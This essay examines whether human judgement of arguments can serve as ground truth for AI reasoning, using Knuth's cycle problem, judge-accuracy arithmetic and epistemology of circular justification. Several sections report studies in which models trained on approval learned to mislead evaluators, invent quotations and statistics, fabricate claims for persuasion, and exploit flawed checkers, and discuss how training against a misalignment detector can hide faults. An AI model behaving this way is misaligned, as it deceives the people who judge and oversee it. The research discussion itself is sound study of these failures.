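# Can human judgement of arguments serve as ground truth for checking AI reasoning?

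## What it takes for a judgement to count as ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a system. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat at a glance, but arguments are harder to judge. Language models, which are AI systems that generate text, now write proofs, explain diagnoses and justify decisions, and nobody can say how often they reason well until someone or something has sorted their good arguments from their bad ones. Human readers are the obvious choice, but people sometimes accept bad arguments for false conclusions. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether this rules out human judgement and what could be used instead.

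### One claim and four ways to check it

In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks. It concerns m³ points, each with three coordinates from 0 to m−1. Three arrows leave every point, each raising a different coordinate by one, except that m−1 wraps round to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes that each pass through every point exactly once, for every m above 2. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. About an hour later, on its 31st exploration, the model produced a short program that appeared to build the routes whenever m is odd. The claim to check is that the program works for every odd m from 3 upwards.

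A person can read the model's reasoning and judge whether it is persuasive. Knuth read the model's log and called its plan of attack "quite admirable". He was judging how the model's reasons struck him, and he did not take that judgement as settling the matter.

Someone can also run the program. Stappers ran it for all fifty odd values of m from 3 to 101, and it succeeded every time. His verdict covers only those values, but Knuth gives figures that help show how far such tests support the rest. For m = 3 there are 11,502 single routes through all the points, and Knuth defines a rule for stretching any of them to larger odd m. The rule still works for 1,012 of them at m = 5, and for 996 at both 5 and 7, so sixteen routes pass the test at 5 and fail it at 7. The 996 routes that pass both tests work for every odd m. Within this family, tests at 5 and 7 would therefore have been enough, but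 no number of further runs could have shown that they were enough.

Knuth wrote a proof in ordinary prose and symbols that covers every odd m at once. When referees accept such a proof, they judge that each step follows as far as they can see. They also fill in missing details and correct small errors themselves. Knuth proves one of the three routes in full and sketches the other two in an appendix. There he prints a condition as s < m+1, although the next clause makes it almost certain that he meant m−1, and a mathematician would correct that without stopping.

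Finally, a program can check a formal proof, which is written in a precisely defined language and applies a stated rule of inference at each step. Kim Morrison formalised Knuth's argument in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking such proofs), and posted the result within days. Knuth was glad, because he had been "getting more errorprone lately". Lean checks that a statement in its own language follows from its axioms. People have to judge whether that statement matches the English one, and a mismatch is called a misformalisation. Lean also doesn't check the prose around the code. For example, Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, a page that states the problem in Lean, includes a comment that the case of even m remains open, but Knuth's revised note contradicts this.

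### Ground truth, soundness and persuasion

In remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, "ground truth" has since the 1960s meant a measurement that someone takes on the spot. Machine learning uses the term more loosely, for the verdict against which researchers score other verdicts and which they do not score in that same comparison. A verdict can therefore be ground truth in one study and not in the next. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which deals with language models that grade other models' answers, takes the human label as the truth and counts every departure from it as the grader's error. In other experiments, researchers score people's judgements against a known solution, which is then the ground truth.

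Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is the product of human choices and that researchers seldom report those choices. They cite a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its makers regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which figure is the right one depends on what the map is for. Högberg and colleagues also mention a difficulty that matters more for AI reasoning, which is that researchers use human labels to train and test systems meant to surpass the labellers. When such a system is right and the labeller is wrong, the test counts the system's answer as an error.

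An argument is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion, together with the steps that lead from one to the other. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, so that the premises could not be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. Invalid arguments are easier to miss when their premises and conclusion are true. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, every pope lives in the Vatican and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All of this was true in his lifetime, but the same form of argument would prove that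 the Earth is a basketball, since both are round. Stappers's step from fifty values of m to all of them is also invalid in this strict sense, but the evidence still makes its conclusion reasonable to believe.

An argument is rigorous to the degree that its steps are explicit and follow stated rules. Ordinary language makes rigour harder to achieve because sentences with the same grammar can have different implications. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" doesn't imply that Clinton is a duck. Logicians therefore build artificial languages in which a sentence's logical form is clear from its grammar. Morrison's proof is written in a language of this kind, Lean, but Knuth's is not.

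An argument is convincing to a judge, whether a person or a system, if that judge accepts it. It is correct if it is sound, regardless of who is judging. Knuth keeps the two apart when he calls a 14-page proof for even m by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro "apparently flawless".

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, measured how often raters prefer the reasoning behind the more accurate answer. Teams solved problems with known answers and wrote out their reasoning, and raters then chose the better justified of two explanations. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices preferred that team's explanation 62.2% of the time and people with expertise in judging reasoning did so 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the misses may be fair judgements of the reasoning, since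 a team can reason well and still reach the less accurate answer. But these teams were trying to be right, and nobody had rewarded them for persuading the raters.

### How to score a judge

Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of arguments for true claims that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate (one minus specificity) is the share of arguments for false claims that the judge accepts. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a judge accepts 90% of the arguments for true claims and 10% of those for false ones. Out of 100 claims, the judge accepts 45 true ones and 5 false ones, so 90% of the accepted claims are true.

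That 90% belongs to the judge and the supply of claims together. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

**odds that an accepted claim is true = odds before judging × (acceptance rate for true claims ÷ false acceptance rate)**

In the example the odds start at 1:1, the ratio of the two rates is 9, and the result is 9:1. The same judge does much worse when true claims are rare:

| Share of claims that are true | Odds before judging | Share the judge accepts | Share of accepted claims that are true |
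|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 18% | 50% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 10.8% | 8.3% |

For this reason *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by the average of the two rates, the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. For this judge the average is 90% in every row, while the last column falls from 90% to 8.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula behind the third column and points out the common mistake of reporting the share of claims a judge accepts as the share that is correct. In the middle row, that would put a system's accuracy at 18% when it is 10%. Even with the same two rates, a judge who does well on textbook exercises may do badly on bold conjectures.

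Counting true and false claims also misses cases where a judge accepts a bad argument for a true claim. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this with access rules, small programs that allow or block a request. The rules are simple enough that a computer can work out exactly which features of a request led to each decision, and so score a model's explanation of it. A checker that tested only whether the model named the right decision picked the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is about what guessing would give.

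### Training signal and final check

Both rates describe a judge's record on arguments from a particular source, and training can change the arguments that source produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Here the human verdict is a training signal. A program that checks each answer can also provide this signal, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes another language model doing so. A verdict is a final check when it comes after the work is finished and decides only whether anyone uses it.

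*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through the difference for a test of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its makers intend. The same arithmetic applies to any judge. Suppose that 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned system, and that the test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of the others. If developers save the test for the end, discard any system that fails and start again with another method, half of the systems that pass will be aligned (the middle row of the table). If they instead train the system to pass the test, the share probably stays near 10%, according to the post, because training turns a detectable fault into an undetectable one. The first result follows from the formula, while the second is an intuition about how training behaves.

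The post compares two ways of looking for a French speaker. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she asks passers-by to translate a sentence. The first person to translate it very likely speaks French. Bob has the same aim, but he puts the sentence and the prize on a poster round the corner. People have looked up the translation by the time they reach him, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence that they speak French.

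In an experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a model's score from a flawed checker rose to 0.940 during training, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The clean result for the final check assumes that each retry is independent of earlier scores. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* concedes that developers usually let those scores guide their next attempt, and the more they do this, the more the final check becomes a training signal again. A commenter objects that the methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case retrying gains little. And if only 1% of systems are aligned and the test passes them twice as often as the rest, a pass raises the chance that a system is aligned to only about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and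 others when held back for the final check. Even so, a judge's false acceptance rate on ordinary arguments is a poor guide to its rate on arguments from a system that was rewarded in training for passing the same judge.

### Shared errors

Adding a second judge to a fallible one catches more false claims only if the two make different errors. Suppose that each judge accepts 5% of false claims, and that a claim passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the second judge accepts 5% of the false claims that the first accepted, so 0.25% of false claims pass. If both judges accept the same false claims, 5% still pass.

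Suppose two checks each accept 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 18, and only 1% of claims are true. If the checks are independent on both true and false claims, their ratios multiply to 324, and about 77% of the claims that pass both are true. If the checks always agree, the ratio stays at 18, and about 15% of the claims that pass both are true.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of language models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as ground truth. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items. They were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation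 r, the panel carries about as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k−1)r) independent judges. Here r was 0.391, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

More accurate judges can still make the same errors as each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

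Some of the errors that models shared in Kohli's figures may have been the annotators' mistakes. A third of the items were the ones on which the annotators disagreed most, and when nine models went against a narrow human majority, the study counted nine errors. It could not detect mistakes by the majority because it treated the majority verdict as correct.

An independent standard is a check that does not share its errors with what it checks or with the other checks in use. Morrison's formal proof is nearly independent as a check on Knuth's reasoning, since Lean would have rejected a gap that a tired reader might miss. It is less independent as a check on the problem statement, because both proofs could rest on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

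People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about where the ground truth for an AI system's arguments should come from. Some hold that it cannot be human judgement, because people accept some false claims and a system trained to win their approval will learn to exploit this. Others reply that every alternative, including experiments, written proofs and computer checks, rests on further arguments that people have to judge. A long-standing view in mathematics is that a proof is an argument mathematicians can read and accept, so a verdict no reader can follow is not yet a proof. Advocates of formal methods answer that a computer-checked proof is an independent standard, because a program applying fixed rules cannot be persuaded.

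## The case against human judgement as ground truth

Critics of human judgement as ground truth point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers for winning approval, which true answers often do, rather than for being true. Random mistakes in people's judgements would mostly cancel out, but people also make systematic mistakes and find some falsehoods more appealing than the truth. People on every side of politics believe such falsehoods, and usually think that only the other side does. Training for approval will therefore reinforce those falsehoods too, even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to deceive.

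The critics apply the same argument to methods meant to strengthen human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to AI assistants and combines their answers. Both methods still favour whatever a person finds convincing enough to accept or pass on. The critics say a method doesn't solve the problem if it works only once people have stopped making systematic mistakes.

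The critics would keep arguments but give them a smaller role. If one judge's acceptance of an argument settles a question, a good argument must never convince anyone of a falsehood, and there can't be good arguments for two contradictory conclusions. Ordinary reasoning routinely breaks this rule. A doctor may find a good argument that a patient has pneumonia and another that she has a blood clot in the lung, and may need both to decide which scan to order. The critics therefore treat arguments as provisional steps in a longer process that can keep considerations on both sides and revise any of them. They don't say what would settle a question at the end of that process, and defenders of human judgement reply that it would be another argument for people to judge.

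### How selection defeats a good judge

An AI system can write many candidate responses and send only the most persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to sway the audience.

The judge from the background section accepts 90% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that the AI writes 20 arguments for each claim and submits any that the judge would accept. A false claim fails only if the judge would reject all 20. If each argument has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the judge accepts about 88% of false claims, along with almost all true ones. Out of 100 claims, the judge accepts 50 true ones and about 44 false ones, so only 53% of the accepted claims are true, down from 90% with one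 argument per claim.

| Arguments tried per claim | False claims that get through | Accepted claims that are true, if half of all claims are true | Accepted claims that are true, if 10% of all claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 11% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% | 10% |

The judge is as careful as before and would still reject nine in ten of the arguments that the AI writes for false claims, but no longer sees the ones they would reject. The ratio of the acceptance rate for true claims to the rate for false claims has fallen from 9 to about 1.1, so acceptance is now almost no evidence that a claim is true.

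A stricter judge takes more attempts to fool. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, more than half of false claims get through after 7 attempts. At 1%, this takes 69 attempts. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore raises the number of attempts needed about tenfold, which is a real gain against a human opponent but a smaller one against a system that can quickly write thousands of arguments.

All of these figures assume that the rejection of one argument does not affect the chance that the next will be accepted. Suppose instead that the judge already knows the answer to half of the false claims and rejects every argument for them, but accepts 20% of the arguments for the rest. The judge still accepts 10% of false claims on the first attempt. After 20 attempts, the judge has accepted only 49% of them, rather than 88%, and 67% of accepted claims are true. If the verdict depended on the claim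 alone, extra attempts would not increase the acceptance rate. Differences of this kind between claims can only lower the 88% figure. It can rise if later arguments are better than earlier ones, as they will be when the system learns from each rejection, for example through training.

The same numbers support the critics' view of arguments as drafts. A judge who saw all 20 arguments would accept about 18 if the claim were true and about 2 if it were false. Under the independence assumption, the chance of accepting more than half of the arguments for a false claim is below one in a million. Much of the damage therefore comes from hiding failed drafts. However, showing the judge every draft would still rely on human judgement of each one.

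### What happened when researchers trained models on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They trained two small models, one to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one from a model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one from a model that imitated the preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison site. They had too few human verdicts on programs to imitate, but they had noticed that people check programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

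Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. The last column of the table covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

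| Task and training reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, imitated chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. They tried as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied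 more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the false acceptance rate rose far less.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They read the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. The model in training was given so little of the passage that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The original study's first author defended leaving out the passage by arguing that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids that this reward model lacked.

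They then repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the shortened passages. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They also accept the general claim that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

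The 2024 figures therefore show that outputs optimised against a poorly informed judge can fool real people, but they are weak evidence about training in which the judge has the facts. In that kind of training, if a system can work out which answer is true, defending that answer is the easiest way to win approval. Selecting for the judge's approval favours falsehood when the system cannot find the truth or the judge cannot recognise it. The case against human judgement is thus strongest on the hardest questions, where people most need AI's help.

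In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), two small models earned reward only for shifting a listener's belief, whether or not their claims were true. The larger model's belief shift against a stubborn listener rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also fabricated more often when they trained against stubborn listeners than against neutral ones, so resistance to persuasion did not prevent fabrication. The experiment shows what a reward for persuasion alone encourages, but not how much of this behaviour would remain if the reward came from people who were trying to be accurate.

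Some people who accept all of this still expect developers to notice and fix a model that is learning to mislead. Wen and colleagues reply that developers usually check by reading a few outputs, which can mislead them as easily as anyone else. The history of Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests a partial answer. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious because the models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. This was obvious from a count of the answers, but nobody could have seen it by reading a single argument, however carefully.

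### Persuasion and judging truth

Critics also cite evidence that AI systems are unusually good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers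 from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems answered almost at once with 294 words on average, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims per conversation changed minds more, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05 between inaccuracy and the feeling that the partner had lied. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, however, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

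These results show that many people respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy, a weakness that selection could exploit. The results don't give a false acceptance rate, because there is no agreed answer to whether a policy is good, and a shift towards it may be a mistake or an improvement. Also, nobody asked the participants to check the arguments or paid them for being right.

Studies that use questions with known answers come closer to testing whether people can judge truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question, while a persuader pushed them, at random, towards the right or the wrong option. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, quiz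 takers chose the option it argued for 88.6% of the time when that option was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

Those rates give a ratio of 1.9 for the model and 2.4 for the human persuaders in the odds formula from the background section. About 66% of the answers that people accepted from the model were right, against 71% of those they accepted from human persuaders. The model was more persuasive, so its success was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Some people would have picked the wrong option anyway, so 45.7% overstates the effect of persuasion, but the model's deceptive attempts left quiz takers less accurate than people who worked alone. The model's influence also declined over the ten questions, so the quiz takers may have been learning how unreliable it was.

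Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found no improvement in accuracy when people questioned a single AI advocate. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, questioned a model arguing for one of them, and chose again. The model argued for the true statement with some participants and for the false one with others. Participants were right 51.25% of the time before the exchange and 48.75% after, not a significant change. Those who read a debate between two opposing models did improve.

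### Whether other checkers fail in the same way

One reply is that selection defeats any checker that sometimes accepts falsehoods, so it gives no special reason to distrust people. Evidence from automated checkers supports the premise. In the training experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the flawed checker was a program. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward came from two automatic tests. Carro and colleagues cite work in which models learned to exploit a weaker AI judge during training.

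But checkers can differ in ways that the reply leaves out. If a checker has any chance of accepting an invalid step, the chance that it does so at least once grows with the number of independent attempts. A checker that never accepted an invalid step would not have this weakness, but no human reader can guarantee that. A known human bias is also harder to fix than a faulty test, because the next reader is likely to share the bias, whereas programmers can repair the test once and rerun it on every earlier answer.

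The reply makes a stronger point about where the critics' own ground truth came from. In the question experiment, the correct answers were the verdicts of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. People also wrote the full sets of program tests without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues counted an evaluator as wrong, they were scoring a hurried human judgement of a persuasive argument against a slower human judgement of the question itself. Their results are evidence against hurried judgement, but Wen and colleagues could not have tested slower judgement, because they treated it as correct.

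### Two senses of being convinced

Defenders of human judgement also reply that people can mean two things when they say an argument convinced them. They may mean that they now lean towards its conclusion, or that they saw the conclusion follow from the premises. In the second case, they could still doubt a premise or fear that they had overlooked something, but they could not accept the premises and deny the conclusion. A step is firm if someone can show that it follows from stated assumptions, and soft if it only makes its conclusion more plausible. The defenders propose keeping soft steps to a minimum and relying on people to judge the firm ones.

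This reply deals with much of the persuasion evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far arguments moved people, and someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes can hardly check what follows from what. A rule that counted only firm steps would remove most of the advantage of making many claims, because loosely relevant facts do not add up to a valid inference, however many there are.

The distinction between checking an argument and being swayed by it fits the evidence from training less well. The programmers in the 2024 experiment could read the code and run it, which is closer to checking than to being swayed, yet they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Some of the trained model's arguments about the passages contained subtle causal fallacies that readers missed. A reader who has overlooked a gap feels the same as one who has checked a complete argument.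 The distinction therefore protects a judge only if something other than the judge's confidence shows which steps are firm, such as a rule that the arguer must state what each step relies on.

It also doesn't catch false premises. The invented statistics about academic publishing would have supported the model's answer if they had been real. A reader could have followed every step from the figures to the conclusion without finding a fault, and would have had to check the passage to learn that the figures weren't in it.

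## The case that every alternative rests on judged arguments

A reader who checks the passage and doesn't find the model's figures can conclude that the model invented them, but only by reasoning that the model was answering from this passage and that genuine figures would appear in it. Defenders of human judgement think that every check depends on reasoning of this kind. When critics deny that human judgement of arguments can be ground truth, defenders ask what could replace it, and for each proposed alternative they name a further argument that somebody must accept before a result counts for or against a claim.

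| Proposed alternative | What it provides | Further argument that people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Measurements and experimental results | The procedure was suitable, and the results support the theory |
| Running a program | The program's output | This output from this code shows that the claim is true |
| Observation and tinkering | Something that somebody saw happen | The event means what the observer takes it to mean |
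| Written proof | A series of steps | The proof itself, since a proof is a kind of argument |
| Computer-checked proof | A program's acceptance of a formal proof | The formal statement matches the claim, and the checking software works as intended |
| Building and testing an AI system | Source code and test results | The code and results support the conclusion about the system |

Anyone who relies on Stappers's fifty successful runs as plain fact has to believe that the code tests whether each route passes through every point once, and that each printed success belongs to the value of m beside it. These beliefs are easy to justify, so usually nobody states them.

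The defenders expect AI systems to write programs that do most of the work, while people judge the arguments about what the outputs show. Their list is hard to fault as a description of how people use tests and proofs, but the dispute is about whether that use makes human judgement the ground truth.

### The regress of justification

The Pyrrhonian sceptics of ancient Greece raised a more general version of the same difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. People disagree about what is true, so they need a criterion to separate true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to settle that disagreement they would already have to know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* restates the problem as two requirements. Nobody can know that a belief from some source is true without first knowing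 that the source is reliable, and nobody can know that the source is reliable without first knowing that some of the beliefs it produces are true. Together, these requirements imply that nobody knows anything.

Suppose someone accepts Morrison's formal proof because Lean accepted it. If asked why they trust Lean, they give an argument about how it works. If asked why they trust that argument, they have three options. They can support each argument with another, but then they would never reach a verdict. They can return to something they have already relied on. For instance, they might cite all the theorems that Lean has checked correctly, when their only reason for thinking the checks were correct is that Lean accepted the theorems. Such circular reasoning seems to support nothing. Or they can stop and say that this point needs no support, which looks arbitrary.

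Human judgement faces the same three options. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as checking a man's honesty by asking him. So the regress gives defenders of human judgement no advantage. If a method can't be ground truth when people need an argument for trusting it, human judgement can't be ground truth either.

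### Why a rule cannot be another premise

The regress can even start inside a single valid argument, as Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* showed in 1895. Philosophers published no reply in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but they now treat the dialogue as a classic. The Tortoise gives Achilles two premises and a conclusion from the geometry of Euclid:

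- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it down, but still does not accept Z. It now wants to know why Z follows from the three premises. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and asks for E. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him that several million remain.

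Every premise that Achilles adds is true, but none of them helps, because the Tortoise never reasons from them. It fails to apply modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* concludes that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms, however good the axioms are. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, says that learning to infer means learning to do something, and that a list of true statements about what follows from what cannot replace it.

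A program that checks proofs avoids the Tortoise's regress because its code carries out each inference without needing a further premise. Its programmers still need reasons to think they wrote the code correctly.

Carroll's dialogue also limits what the defenders can claim. Someone who accepts an argument for trusting Lean has made an inference. If that inference could count only after someone had judged an argument for it, the reader would need an endless series of further arguments, as Achilles does. People and programs must therefore simply take some steps without an argument behind them, so it can't be strictly true that everything rests on judged arguments.

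### Circular support for basic sources

The philosopher William Alston found the same pattern in perception. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he imagines that you say you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and he wants to check. He could look for himself, but then he would be trusting perception. He could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. If another instrument read the photographs, somebody would have to read that instrument. Even an ecology exact enough to predict the bird's position would depend on earlier observations.

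Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and both deductive and inductive reasoning are basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. The simplest argument for perception's reliability is its track record. Someone lists a large sample of perceptual beliefs, reports that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But they could only find out that those beliefs were true by using perception. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary question-begging because the conclusion is not among the premises.

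Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified whenever it comes from experience in the usual way and nothing counts against it. Then the premises are justified before anyone has asked whether perception is reliable, and they can support the claim that it is. The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they would doubt its premises too. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston admits a more serious weakness. A believer in crystal balls could also say that, if crystal-gazing is reliable, its record will show it. The same defence can be made for any method, so it doesn't help separate reliable methods from unreliable ones.

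Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne shows how a circular check can fail to test anything. Roxanne has never tested her petrol gauge. When it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full and records that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but a broken gauge would have got the same perfect score. Researchers would make the same mistake if they scored a judge against labels taken from that judge's own verdicts.

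Not every circular check is as bad as hers. Wen and colleagues used slow human verdicts as ground truth for hurried ones. This is circular as a test of human judgement as a whole, but the hurried verdicts could disagree with the slow ones, and often did. Alston makes a similar observation about perception. Successful predictions and agreement among observers both support trusting it, but people learn of both by looking and listening, so the support is circular. Even so, predictions can fail and observers can disagree. The useful question when choosing a method is whether the check could have gone against it.

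### Three answers and what each implies for a checking method

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Critics call this arbitrary, and Alston replies that their own stopping point would be just as arbitrary. Suppose that seeing a tree cannot justify you in believing it is there unless you are also justified in believing that sight is reliable. By the same reasoning, seeing the tree and having that justified belief is not enough either, unless you are justified in believing that the combination is reliable, and so on forever. Since people have to stop somewhere, Alston asks why they shouldn't stop at the first step, with seeing the tree.

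On this view, a person can trust their reading of a symbol on a screen, or a step as short as modus ponens, without an argument. The view gives much less support for trusting the feeling of being convinced by a long, persuasive text. Anyone who trusts a large piece of software or a language model still needs to give reasons for doing so.

Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system. On this view, we can trust a checking method when its results agree with those of other methods, as Stappers's runs, Knuth's written proof and Morrison's formal proof do. If the program had failed at m = 7, a reader convinced by Knuth's proof would have had to reconsider, so human judgement is one source of evidence among several and can be overruled. James Van Cleve objects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a coherentist could go through the same steps as Roxanne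 and still count the result as knowledge. Agreement between methods also adds little support when they share errors, as Kohli's nine language models did.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable enough process produced it, even if no one can show that the process is reliable. A good proof checker could then give justified beliefs to users who have never considered an argument for trusting it, which contradicts the defenders' claim that every method needs such an argument. Richard Fumerton objects that reliabilism would let people use perception to justify trust in perception, and he takes this as a strong reason to reject the theory. Even if he is wrong, reliabilism implies only that a reliable checker would produce justified beliefs, and a developer choosing between two checkers still needs to find out which one is reliable.

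The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution, though it expects most philosophers would rather accept some circularity than conclude that knowledge is impossible. None of the three answers treats a person's verdict on a whole argument as final. Foundationalism comes closest, but it treats only ordinary perception and very short steps of reasoning that way.

### Which people do the judging

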